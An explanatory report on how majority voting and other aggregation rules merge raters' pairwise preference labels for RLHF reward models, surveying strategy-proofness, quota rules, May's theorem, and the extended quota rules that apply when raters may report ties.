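# Majority voting on pairwise human labels when raters are indifferent or strategic

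## How raters' comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Developers first use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. When several people judge the same pair and disagree, developers commonly take a majority vote, which is an election with two candidates. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, has exact results about such elections. One is a full list of the rules that count every voter equally and under which no voter gains by lying, even when voters may say the two candidates are equally good.

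This report uses "rater" for what the literature also calls an annotator, labeler or evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats raters' work as one part of post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text. Other parts teach the model to follow instructions, or reward it for correct answers in domains where a program can check them. Human comparisons matter most where no program can check the output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

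### From the rater's screen to the policy

A rater sees a prompt and two responses, a and b, and reports a judgment. The available choices vary between studies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Raters could prefer either clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that raters could not compare. Wang and colleagues' raters chose one of six grades, from "much better" for a to "much better" for b, or reported that neither response was valid, but they could not report a tie.

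To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses. They then split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Whatever interface raters use, the result is a set of pairwise labels. In each label, one rater reports that response a is better, that response b is better, or that the two are tied.

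The next step is to merge the raters' reports on each pair, but often there is only one. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a public dataset in which four raters judged every pair, and keeps one of the four reports at random to imitate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which most comparisons have a single rater.

When a pair has several reports, developers need an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the raters' reports on that pair into one collective label. Majority vote is the simplest. Wang and colleagues instead collect three to five scores per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, keep the three that agree most, drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and round the average to the nearest whole number. They exclude pairs that round to zero from reward-model training. This rule can give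 a different result from majority vote. If two raters slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded despite the two-to-one majority.

The labels then train the reward model. The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the chance that a rater prefers a to b to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

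$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r_\theta$ is the reward model and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only gaps matter, since adding the same number to both scores changes nothing. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the loss

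$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the label favours and $y_l$ the other one. The average runs over all the comparisons in the dataset. A label that contradicts the current scores has a strong pull on them, and a label that the model already predicts with confidence has almost none.

The last step is to train the policy, which is the technical name for the language model when it chooses responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the exact optimum of this objective. The policy's odds of writing a rather than b equal the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.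 If two raters in three prefer a, the score gap is about 0.69, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by about a thousand. A modest lead among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the policy, so a rater who cares how the model behaves has some reason to care about a single label.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Rawat notes that this does nothing to settle whose preferences count, because the policy still contains the score difference implicitly.

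### Merging pair by pair and pooled training

Suppose three raters judge one pair, and two prefer a while one prefers b. A developer can merge their reports before training. Majority rule produces a single record, "a beats b", and discards the dissenting vote. The loss on that record keeps falling as the gap $d = r(a) - r(b)$ widens, so only other pairs and the limits of the training run stop the gap from growing.

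In pooled training, the alternative, the developer fits one reward model to all raters' labels without recording who gave which. The same pair now contributes three records, with a total loss of $-2\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 2/3$, or $d = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If nothing else affected the fit, the model would reproduce the raters' two-to-one split.

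*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the assumption behind pooling, which is that each label is a random draw from a population and the probability the reward model estimates is the share of that population preferring a. Without this assumption, datasets with one rater per pair would be unusable, because the model has to infer the split on one pair from single labels on many similar pairs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models both ways on the same data. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the model trained on merged labels gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning, against 67% for the model trained on every label. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Merging produced more decisive scores, as the arithmetic suggests. But training on every label preserved disagreement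 much less well than the three-rater example suggests. Even the models trained this way favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed.

When raters' labels are merged pair by pair, each merge is a two-candidate election with one set of reports and one winner, so theorems about such elections apply exactly. Their guarantee covers only the merged label, not the reward model trained on thousands of such labels. Pooled training has no separate election for each pair, because all the labels affect shared parameters at once. The result is an implicit voting rule over many responses, closely related to the Borda count, which scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

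### Properties of an aggregation rule

Three raters, Ines, Jonas and Kofi, compare two responses, a and b. A rater has a strict preference if she ranks one response above the other. A weak order is a ranking that also allows indifference, so it can put a first, put b first, or rank them level. In the theory, a tie label means indifference. Three raters can produce eight combinations of strict reports, or 27 if ties are allowed. Ties are common in practice. In *ResponseRank*, 26% of the MultiPref reports are ties, and the experiments ignore them in both training and evaluation.

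Six properties describe what one might want from a rule.

- A rule is *single-valued* if it always returns a or b; majority rule does so for three strict reports, but if Ines prefers a, Jonas prefers b and Kofi reports a tie, it has no answer until someone adds a tie-break.
- A rule is *anonymous* if the result depends only on how many raters gave each report; under majority rule two reports for a and one for b give a whoever the dissenter is, whereas "do what Ines says" is not anonymous.
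- A rule is *neutral* if swapping the two responses in every report swaps the result; "a wins unless all three prefer b" fails, because a wins with one supporter against two and also with two against one.
- A rule is *onto* if each response wins for at least one set of reports, which excludes a rule that returns a whatever Ines, Jonas and Kofi report.
- A rule is *unanimous* if it picks a whenever someone prefers a and nobody prefers b, and likewise for b; if Ines prefers a and the other two report ties, a has to win.
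- A rule is *strategy-proof* if no rater can ever get a result she likes better by reporting falsely; under majority rule Ines can only hurt a by reporting b, but under a rule that picks the response with fewer votes, she would help a by reporting b whenever Jonas and Kofi split.

*Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020) formally defines strategy-proofness as a demanding condition, which must hold for every rater, every true preference, every possible false report and every combination of reports from the others. A rater under such a rule doesn't need to guess what anyone else will do. But the definition covers only one rater acting alone and leaves open what a group could achieve together.

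### Why two options are special

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that choose a single winner from at least three possible winners, when voters may rank the options in any order. Under every such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. A dictatorship is not anonymous, so anonymity and strategy-proofness conflict as soon as there are three alternatives, as Basile and colleagues note.

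A rater can gain by not naming her true favourite. Suppose the three raters each name one of the responses a, b and c, and ties go to the response that comes first alphabetically. Ines ranks c above b above a, Jonas puts b first, and Kofi puts a first. If everyone is honest, each response gets one vote and a wins, which is the worst result for Ines. She can't make c win, but if she names b instead, b wins with two votes, and she prefers b to a.

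With only two responses, Ines has no third one to support as a compromise. She can misreport her preference only by supporting the response she likes less or by claiming to be indifferent. Neither can help her under a rule where extra support never hurts a response. Majority rule is such a rule, and for an odd number of raters with strict preferences, it is the only one that is anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof.

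The exemption applies only to a single pair. A policy can put probability on any of countless responses, and a rater may care about that policy rather than about any one label. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore defines strategy-proofness in terms of the final policy, requiring that no rater can raise that policy's expected value to her by misrepresenting her preferences in her labels. A rule can be strategy-proof for each label separately and still not meet this definition.

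### Raters as voters with a stake

All these definitions treat raters as voters who care which response wins, or how the trained model behaves, and who might misreport to get their way. A contractor paid by the hour may not care about either. Rawat lists strategic, ideologically motivated and inattentive raters as possibilities. There is stronger evidence that raters have preferences of their own than that they misreport strategically. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs. Across the two datasets they studied, they traced over 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts rather than to errors.

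How much a lie would matter depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can be an extension of the designers, answering as the designers would if they had the time. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can be a representative sample of the public, with the authority to make decisions that bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

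Strategy-proofness matters most on the authority view, because raters there are entitled to want a particular outcome, and a rule that rewards misreporting gives extra power to whoever learns to exploit it. Coyne calls majority rule the default way to settle disagreement in this setting because it is often thought to give even the losing side a reason to comply.

On the evidence view, a rater's agenda does harm because her reports may no longer reflect what she knows. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting on factual questions, requires independent judgments that are right more often than not, and a rater who reports what she would like to be true isn't providing one. If the evidence concerns a community's opinions, Coyne would pass on the percentage instead of merging the labels by majority, since the goal is to measure the spread of opinion.

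Coyne attributes the extension view to Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened applicants partly by agreement with the researchers. Strategy-proofness removes any reason for a rater to misstate her own preference, but on this view the designers want her to report theirs. A partisan who sincerely reports her own views therefore spoils the data just as a liar does, and the remedy is to check her labels against the designers' own.

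## Two options and no ties: majority and quota rules

If raters have the authority to decide how a model behaves, as on one of Coyne's three views, a developer needs to know which aggregation rules give raters no reason to lie. The answer is simplest when every rater strictly prefers one of the two responses, a or b, and the rule must choose one of them. Every anonymous and strategy-proof rule then chooses a if the number of raters who prefer it reaches a fixed threshold, and the developer can choose only the threshold.

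Five raters can produce 32 combinations of strict reports. A single-valued rule assigns a or b to each combination, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, about 4.3 billion. Only 64 of these are anonymous, seven of the 64 are also strategy-proof, and one of the seven, majority rule, is also neutral.

### From reports to a count, and from a count to a quota

The result of an anonymous rule depends only on how many raters gave each report. When all reports are strict, it depends only on $m$, the number of raters who prefer a, since the rest prefer b. With five raters, $m$ runs from 0 to 5, so an anonymous rule assigns one of two results to each of six values of $m$, and there are $2^6 = 64$ such rules.

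Many of the 64 rules are absurd. Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) mentions the rule that picks an option whenever an odd number of voters support it. With five raters, option a wins with one, three or five supporters and loses with none, two or four. This rule is anonymous, and it is also neutral because swapping all five reports turns an odd count into an even one. But if four raters prefer a, b wins, and any one of the four can make option a win by reporting b.

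The same strategy works against any rule under which a response can lose by gaining support. Suppose a wins when $m$ raters prefer it but loses when $m+1$ do. If $m+1$ raters prefer a and Ines is one of them, b wins if she reports honestly. If she reports b instead, the count falls to $m$ and a wins. A strategy-proof rule must therefore be monotone, meaning that a response that wins at one count also wins at every higher count. Grossi proves this for any number of options, provided the rule always selects a single winner.

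Conversely, every monotone rule is strategy-proof. With two options, a rater who lies can only reduce support for the response she prefers, and under a monotone rule that never helps her. An anonymous rule on strict reports is therefore strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone.

A monotone list of results consists of some number of b's followed by a's, and the only choice left is where the a's begin. If $k$ is the smallest count at which a wins, the rule is

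$$\mu_k = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } m \ge k \\ b & \text{if } m < k \end{cases} \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n+1$$

where $n$ is the number of raters. These are the quota rules, and there are $n+2$ of them. Basile and colleagues credit the result to a corollary in a 1983 book by the economist Hervé Moulin, as does Gallo (2024), in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*. For five raters the full list is short:

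| Quota $k$ | $m=0$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | a | a | a | a | a always wins |
| 1 | b | a | a | a | a | a | b needs all five raters |
| 2 | b | b | a | a | a | a | b needs at least four |
| 3 | b | b | b | a | a | a | majority |
| 4 | b | b | b | b | a | a | a needs at least four |
| 5 | b | b | b | b | b | a | a needs all five |
| 6 | b | b | b | b | b | b | b always wins |

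Quotas 0 and 6 are trivially strategy-proof because no report has any effect. Lahiri and Pramanik (2017) point out in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives* that with two options, a rule that is not onto must be constant, so requiring the rule to be onto removes these two quotas and no others.

Anonymity excludes many rules that strategy-proofness allows. Without it, strategy-proofness would leave 7,581 rules for five raters, including dictatorships and rules that give one rater three votes. Some of the excluded rules are useful. For example, a developer who wants both doctors and laypeople to approve of a medical answer could require a to reach a separate quota in each group. Gallo uses a two-quota rule to choose where to build a public facility, with one quota for each of two types of resident. Such a rule is strategy-proof because extra support for a never hurts a,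 but it treats raters alike only within their own group.

### Five raters and a quota of three

Suppose Ines prefers a and the other four raters report either option, honestly or not. Only the number of them who report a matters, so there are five cases to check under quota 3.

| Others reporting a | Ines reports a | Ines reports b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | count 1, b wins | count 0, b wins |
| 1 | count 2, b wins | count 1, b wins |
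| 2 | count 3, a wins | count 2, b wins |
| 3 | count 4, a wins | count 3, a wins |
| 4 | count 5, a wins | count 4, a wins |

In four of the cases her report doesn't change the result. When the others split two to two, a wins if she reports honestly and b wins if she lies. If she prefers b instead, lying makes a win in the middle row of the table and has no effect in the other rows. Under a general quota $k$, a rater can change the result only when exactly $k-1$ of the others report a, and then she does best by telling the truth.

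### Neutrality and odd panels

Neutrality requires that both responses need the same number of supporters to win. Under quota $k$, a needs $k$ supporters. Response b wins if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ raters prefer a, so it needs $n+1-k$. These numbers are equal only if $k = (n+1)/2$. For five raters, that quota is 3, which is majority rule. For an even number of raters, $(n+1)/2$ is not a whole number, so no quota rule is neutral.

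With an even number of raters, anonymity and neutrality conflict even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose four raters split two to two. If all four switch sides, the count is unchanged, so an anonymous rule must return the same response, while a neutral rule must return the other one. A single-valued rule can't do both. The MultiPref dataset has panels of this size, and six of the 16 possible combinations of strict reports are even splits. A developer who merges such labels has to allow ties, set the quota at two or three and so favour one response, or give one rater a casting vote.

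A fifth rater avoids the choice as long as all five report a strict preference, which is the main argument for panels with an odd number of raters. There is also a strong argument for using majority rule on such panels, because any other rule for merging strict labels sometimes returns no winner, treats raters or responses unequally, or rewards a false report.

Favouring one response is sometimes reasonable, though. If b is the current model's response and a comes from a proposed replacement, a developer may want more than a bare majority for a before switching. It is hard to justify abandoning neutrality when a and b are two samples from the same model in random order, since nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

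Grossi makes this precise with a statistical argument for majority rule. If equally accurate raters meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, and neither response is more likely to be better at the outset, the majority's choice is more likely to be right. Suppose the same conditions hold, but earlier tests make b three times as likely as a to be better. If each of five raters is right two times in three, each vote by which a leads doubles the odds in its favour. A three-to-two vote for a doubles the odds once, which is not enough to overcome the initial three-to-one odds against it, but a four-to-one vote multiplies them by eight, which is enough. The best rule for this developer is therefore quota 4, which is just as strategy-proof as majority rule.

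### May's theorem

The best-known theorem about majority rule, from May's (1952) *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, predates the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by more than twenty years and does not cover lying. It allows voters to be indifferent and the group's result to be a tie. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, codes each voter's report as 1 for a, −1 for b or 0 for indifference, and the group's result takes one of the same three values. Simple majority returns a if more voters prefer a than b, b if more prefer b, and a tie if the numbers are equal. Indifferent voters therefore count as if they had abstained, as *An extension and an alternative characterization of May's theorem* observes.

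May's theorem shows that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give exactly one of the three results for every set of reports, and it must be anonymous and neutral. The fourth condition is positive responsiveness, which means that if the result is a or a tie and one voter changes her report in a's favour, the result must be a. Such a change can be from b to indifference, from indifference to a, or from b to a.

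The proof starts with the case where as many voters prefer a as prefer b. Reversing every voter's preference leaves these counts unchanged, so the result must stay the same by anonymity. It must also reverse by neutrality, so it is a tie. If a leads by one, changing one of its supporters to indifferent produces equal counts and therefore a tie. When she changes back, a wins by positive responsiveness. Repeating this step shows that a also wins with a lead of two, and so on up to unanimity. By neutrality, b wins whenever it leads.

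Hansen also gives rules that each fail only one of the four conditions, which shows that none is redundant. Counting one voter twice violates anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for option a to win violates neutrality. Declaring a tie unless all voters agree violates positive responsiveness, because when voters are divided, one voter's change of mind may leave the tie in place.

Positive responsiveness has two parts. The first is monotonicity, meaning that a change in a's favour never moves the result away from a. The second is that a single such change breaks a tie. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, uses "positive responsiveness" for the first part alone and notes that some authors include the second. How May's condition relates to strategy-proofness depends on whether the result can be a tie.

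A single-valued rule never produces a tie, so positive responsiveness is the same as monotonicity. For a choice between two responses, monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness, even if raters may be indifferent, because an indifferent rater has nothing to gain from either result. Grossi can therefore derive the odd-panel result directly from May's theorem by replacing positive responsiveness with strategy-proofness.

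If the result can be a tie, positive responsiveness is a stronger condition than strategy-proofness. Defining strategy-proofness then requires an assumption about how raters rank a tie against a win for either response. The natural assumption is that a rater who prefers a ranks a tie below a win for a and above a win for b. Under this assumption, strategy-proofness requires monotonicity but doesn't require a single changed label to break a tie. For example, the rule that declares a tie unless all raters agree is strategy-proof, because a rater who lies can only turn a win for her favourite into a tie, or a tie into a loss.

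So May's theorem would be false if strategy-proofness replaced positive responsiveness. Grossi states that, for strict reports, anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity leave only quota rules, under which a response wins if it reaches a quota above half the voters, and otherwise the result is a tie. For five raters the quota can be 3, 4, 5 or an unreachable 6, which makes every result a tie. All four rules treat raters and responses alike and none rewards lying, but majority, with a quota of 3, produces the fewest ties.

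### When honesty makes no difference

A strategy-proof rule makes honest reporting a weakly dominant strategy. Whatever the others do, no other report gives the rater a better result, but some other report may do equally well. In the table for quota 3, lying did Ines no harm in four of the five cases. A rater who is sure her report will not be decisive has no reason to report honestly if she cares only about the result.

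This allows misreporting to be stable. Suppose all five raters prefer a, but all five report b. Then b wins, and no rater can change that by correcting her own label. The reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only her own. In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many strategy-proof procedures have equilibria with the wrong outcome. They propose a stricter standard, under which truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium must give the right outcome. Majority rule fails this standard, and changing the quota does not help. Under quota 1, for instance, if all five raters prefer b but two report a, neither of the two can make b win by switching alone.

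*Strategy-Proof Mechanism Design with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Nishizaki, 2018) shows that majority rule still gives the right result if only a limited number of voters misreport when doing so leaves them no worse off. If $n_a$ of $n$ voters prefer a, the result holds when fewer than $n_a - n/2$ voters are of this kind, because the remaining honest supporters of a are still a majority. With five raters, the rule can tolerate two such voters if all five prefer a, but none if the true split is three to two. An equilibrium in which everyone misreports would need some common cause, such as a shared belief about which answer the developer wants.

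There is also evidence that people do not always use a dominant strategy when they have one. Saijo and colleagues cite experiments on second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and on a procedure for funding public projects. Very few participants reported their true value for the item or project, although doing so was a dominant strategy. These procedures are much harder to understand than a vote between two responses, so the results are weak evidence of how often raters would misreport. They do show that people may misreport even when a procedure has been proven strategy-proof, so their actual behavior still needs to be checked.

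For pairwise labels, carelessness may be a larger problem than strategic voting. Strategy-proofness concerns a rater who already knows which response she prefers, but finding out can require reading two long answers closely. If each of the other four raters independently has a 90% chance of reporting a, they split two to two in only about 5% of cases. If Ines tosses a coin instead of reading, she therefore changes the result to the response she would have liked less about 2.4% of the time. That figure rises to almost 19% if the others are equally likely to report a or b. Even a rater who cares about the outcome therefore has little reason to read closely when she expects the others to agree.

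## Which rules remain when raters may be indifferent

A rater who finds two responses equally good can't answer honestly if she must pick one, so many interfaces let her report a tie. Allowing ties greatly enlarges the set of anonymous and strategy-proof rules. For five raters, it grows from seven rules to 64. The larger set still includes majority rule, but it also includes rules under which a response can win with half as many supporters as opponents, or lose even though nobody prefers the other one.

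### A triangle of counts

Let $p$ be the number of raters who prefer a and $q$ the number who prefer b. The other $n-p-q$ raters report ties. The result of an anonymous rule depends only on $p$ and $q$, and because $p+q \le n$, the possible pairs $(p,q)$ form a triangular grid. A single-valued anonymous rule assigns a or b to each point, so it is a two-colouring of the grid. *Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2020) uses this picture to describe strategy-proof rules by the shape of the coloured regions.

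For three raters the grid has ten points. This is the colouring for simple majority, with b winning when the two responses have equal support:

| | $p=0$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=3$ | b | | | |
| $q=2$ | b | b | | |
| $q=1$ | b | b | a | |
| $q=0$ | b | a | a | a |

The strict reports lie on the slanted edge from top left to bottom right. At the bottom left, all three raters report ties. Each of the 10 points can take either colour, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ anonymous rules for three raters. For five raters the grid has 21 points, which gives about 2.1 million rules.

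### Which colourings are strategy-proof

Changing one report from a tie to $a$ raises $p$ by one, changing it from $b$ to a tie lowers $q$ by one, and changing it from $b$ to $a$ does both. As with strict reports, an anonymous rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is monotone, meaning that none of these changes turns a win for $a$ into a loss. In the table, a step right, a step down, or both together must never lead from an $a$ to a $b$.

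Suppose a rule breaks this condition when one report changes from a tie to $a$, so that $a$ wins at $(p,q)$ but $b$ wins at $(p+1,q)$. At $(p+1,q)$, any rater who prefers $a$ can make $a$ win by reporting a tie. Now suppose the rule breaks it when one report changes from $b$ to a tie, so that $a$ wins at $(p,q)$ but $b$ wins at $(p,q-1)$. At $(p,q)$, any rater who prefers $b$ can make $b$ win by reporting a tie. A change from $b$ to $a$ combines these two changes, so it needs no separate check.

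Conversely, a rule that meets the condition is strategy-proof because a rater cannot help the response they prefer by lying, even by reporting a false tie. The same reasoning applies when reports are strict.

Both kinds of manipulation in this proof use a false tie. Lahiri and Pramanik accordingly state as a lemma that, with two options, a rule is strategy-proof if no voter with a preference can ever gain by claiming to be indifferent. If a tie counts as abstaining, this condition is the participation property, which rules out the "no-show paradox" of a voter getting a better result by not voting. A developer can therefore test a proposed rule for merging labels by looking only for cases where a rater with a preference would do better to report a tie.

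All the restrictions come from raters who have a preference and might hide it. Raters who really are indifferent add none, since they have nothing to gain from either result.

This still allows a rule to use other information from indifferent raters. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2024) gives an example in which two voters rank three options, but only a or b can win. Option b wins if the first voter prefers it to a, or if she is indifferent between them and likes c better than both. Otherwise a wins. Neither voter can gain by lying, yet when the first voter is indifferent between a and b, her opinion of c decides the winner. Raters supply this kind of information when they rank many responses at once, as InstructGPT's did, but not when they can report only a, b or a tie.

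The same freedom means that strategy-proofness gives an indifferent rater no reason to be honest. Suppose Ines prefers a, Jonas prefers b and Kofi is indifferent. Under the rule in the table, b wins if Kofi reports a tie and a wins if he reports a. He likes both results equally, so his report may depend on a coin toss or a wish to seem decisive.

### Quotas applied in turn

Under a quota rule with $n$ raters, a needs $k$ supporters to win and b needs $n+1-k$. If every rater takes a side, one of them must reach its quota, but if some raters report ties, both can fall short. For example, with five raters and a quota of three, two reports for a, one for b and two ties do not determine a winner.

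Basile and colleagues deal with the open cases by applying further quotas. An extended quota rule has a list of different whole numbers $(k_0, k_1, \dots, k_r)$ between 0 and $n+1$, and the last must be 0 or $n+1$. The procedure starts with $k_0$ and applies the same test to each quota $k$ in turn:

$$\text{a wins if } p \ge k, \qquad \text{b wins if } q \ge n+1-k, \qquad \text{otherwise go to the next quota.}$$

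The two responses can't both pass the test, because that would take $n+1$ raters. The last number sets a default for every case still open. If it is 0, $a$ wins because it needs no supporters, and if it is $n+1$, $b$ wins.

They prove that a rule for two options is anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if it is an extended quota rule. When every rater reports a strict preference, the first quota always determines the result, so the extended rule gives the same result as the ordinary quota rule $k_0$.

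Basile and colleagues give an example with eleven voters, in which b is the status quo and a is a proposed change. The list is (5, 2, 12). Here is the procedure on five sets of reports:

| Prefer a | Prefer b | Ties | Quota 5: a needs 5, b needs 7 | Quota 2: a needs 2, b needs 10 | Quota 12: b wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | a wins | | |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | b wins | | |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | open | a wins | |
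| 1 | 4 | 6 | open | open | b wins |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | open | open | b wins |

Option a loses with four supporters and seven opponents but wins with three supporters and six opponents, because b then lacks the seven supporters it needs to block the change. The full list of quotas is equivalent to a simpler rule under which a wins if at least two voters prefer it and at most six prefer b. Five supporters are always enough because they leave at most six opponents among the eleven voters.

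Different lists can describe the same rule. For example, (5, 2, 7, 12) and (5, 2, 9, 12) give the same results as (5, 2, 12). After quotas 5 and 2, every undecided case has at most one supporter of a, so a quota of 7 or 9 could only make b win, which the final 12 does anyway. A quota that lies between two earlier ones never decides a case. Basile and colleagues prove that each onto rule has exactly one list without such redundant entries, which is also the shortest. After the first quota, the quotas in this list are alternately above and below all the earlier ones.

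For simple majority among three raters, with ties going to b, the list is (2, 3, 1, 4). Under quota 2, either response needs two supporters to win, which settles six of the ten points in the triangle. At the other four points, each response has at most one supporter. Quota 3 requires three supporters for a but only one for b, so b wins if it has a supporter, even if a has one too. Quota 1 then makes a win if only a has a supporter. The final 4 gives b the remaining case, where all three raters are indifferent. If ties go to a instead, the list is (2, 1, 3, 0).

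Majority is easy to state in words, but it uses every available quota, so no list without redundant entries is longer. For five raters, with ties going to b, the list is (3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6).

### Why every strategy-proof rule has such a list

The grid gives a short argument for the difficult half of the theorem. On strict reports, an anonymous and strategy-proof rule must be a quota rule, with quota $k_0$. Since a wins with $k_0$ supporters when everyone else prefers b, it also wins with at least $k_0$ supporters when some of the others report ties, because those changes favour a. Likewise, b wins whenever it has at least $n+1-k_0$ supporters. The open points form a rectangle with $k_0$ columns and $n+1-k_0$ rows.

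If a wins at the corner of this rectangle where $p$ and $q$ are both largest, it also wins in the whole column below, since those points have the same number of supporters and fewer opponents. If b wins at that corner, it also wins in the whole row to the left, for the same reason. Removing that column or row leaves a smaller rectangle with a new corner, and the same argument applies until no points are left.

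Each removal is one step of the quota procedure. Removing the column with $p$ supporters of a means applying quota $p$, and removing the row with $q$ supporters of b means applying quota $n+1-q$. The last removal is always the column $p=0$ or the row $q=0$, so the final quota is 0 or $n+1$. If several columns or several rows are removed consecutively, only the last needs an entry in the list.

For three raters and simple majority, the rectangle has two columns and two rows. At its corner, a and b have one supporter each and b wins, so the row $q=1$ is removed first. At the next corner, a has one supporter and b has none, so the column $p=1$ is removed next. The only point left is the one where everyone reports a tie. These steps give the quotas 3, 1 and 4 after the initial 2.

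### From n + 2 rules to 2ⁿ⁺¹

Each additional rater adds one quota rule when raters can't report ties, but doubles the number of rules when they can. The doubling comes from the choice of winner at the bottom-left point of the triangle, where all raters report ties. If a wins there, it wins whenever nobody prefers b, which settles the bottom row. If b wins there, it wins whenever nobody prefers a, which settles the left column. In both cases, the remaining points form the triangle for one fewer rater, and any strategy-proof colouring of that smaller triangle completes the rule.

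With no raters there are two rules, "always a" and "always b". Each additional rater doubles the number, so $n$ raters give $2^{n+1}$ rules. Three raters give 16 rules instead of five, and eleven raters give 4,096 instead of 13.

*Geometry of anonymous binary social choices that are strategy-proof* describes each rule by these rows and columns. In the eleven-voter example, the rule assigns the first two columns to b, then seven rows to a, then the last three columns to b. This is a sequence of twelve choices between a row and a column, and any other sequence of twelve such choices also gives a strategy-proof rule.

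For two raters, the eight rules fit in one table. Each column is a pair of reports, in either order.

| List | a, a | a, tie | a, b | tie, tie | tie, b | b, b | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3) | b | b | b | b | b | b | b always wins |
| (2, 3) | a | b | b | b | b | b | a needs both raters |
| (2, 1, 3) | a | a | b | b | b | b | majority, ties go to b |
| (1, 3) | a | a | a | b | b | b | a needs one rater |
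| (2, 0) | a | a | b | a | b | b | b needs one rater |
| (1, 2, 0) | a | a | a | a | b | b | majority, ties go to a |
| (1, 0) | a | a | a | a | a | b | b needs both raters |
| (0) | a | a | a | a | a | a | a always wins |

Without ties, only the columns "a, a", "a, b" and "b, b" exist, and the eight rules reduce to four. For example, the three lists that begin with 1 all choose a when the raters disagree. They differ only when at least one rater reports a tie.

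### A quota that shifts with the number of ties

Lahiri and Pramanik describe the same rules in a form closer to what a developer might write. Each rule counts the raters who take a side and sets a separate quota for each possible count. If enough raters are indifferent, a default response wins whatever the others prefer.

The eleven-voter rule looks like this in their terms:

| Raters who take a side | Supporters a needs |
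|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | b wins by default |
| 2 to 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 11 | 5 |

Suppose three raters decide by simple majority, and an even split goes to option b. Option a then needs one supporter if only one rater takes a side, and two if two or three do. The default applies only if all three raters report a tie.

When one more rater takes a side, *a*'s quota must either stay the same or rise by one. If it rose by two, a rater who supports *a* could make *a* lose by voting for it. If it fell, a rater who supports *b* could make *a* win by voting for *b*. In both cases, the rater would do better to report a tie.

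A rule must also meet a condition on when it keeps the default, and rules that require a minimum turnout, which are common, break it. Suppose a developer with five raters keeps the default, b, unless at least three take a side, and otherwise follows the majority of those who do. Two raters prefer a, Ines prefers b and two report ties. Three raters have taken a side, so a wins by two to one. If Ines reports a tie instead, only two have taken a side and b stays, so the minimum turnout gives her a reason to hide her preference.

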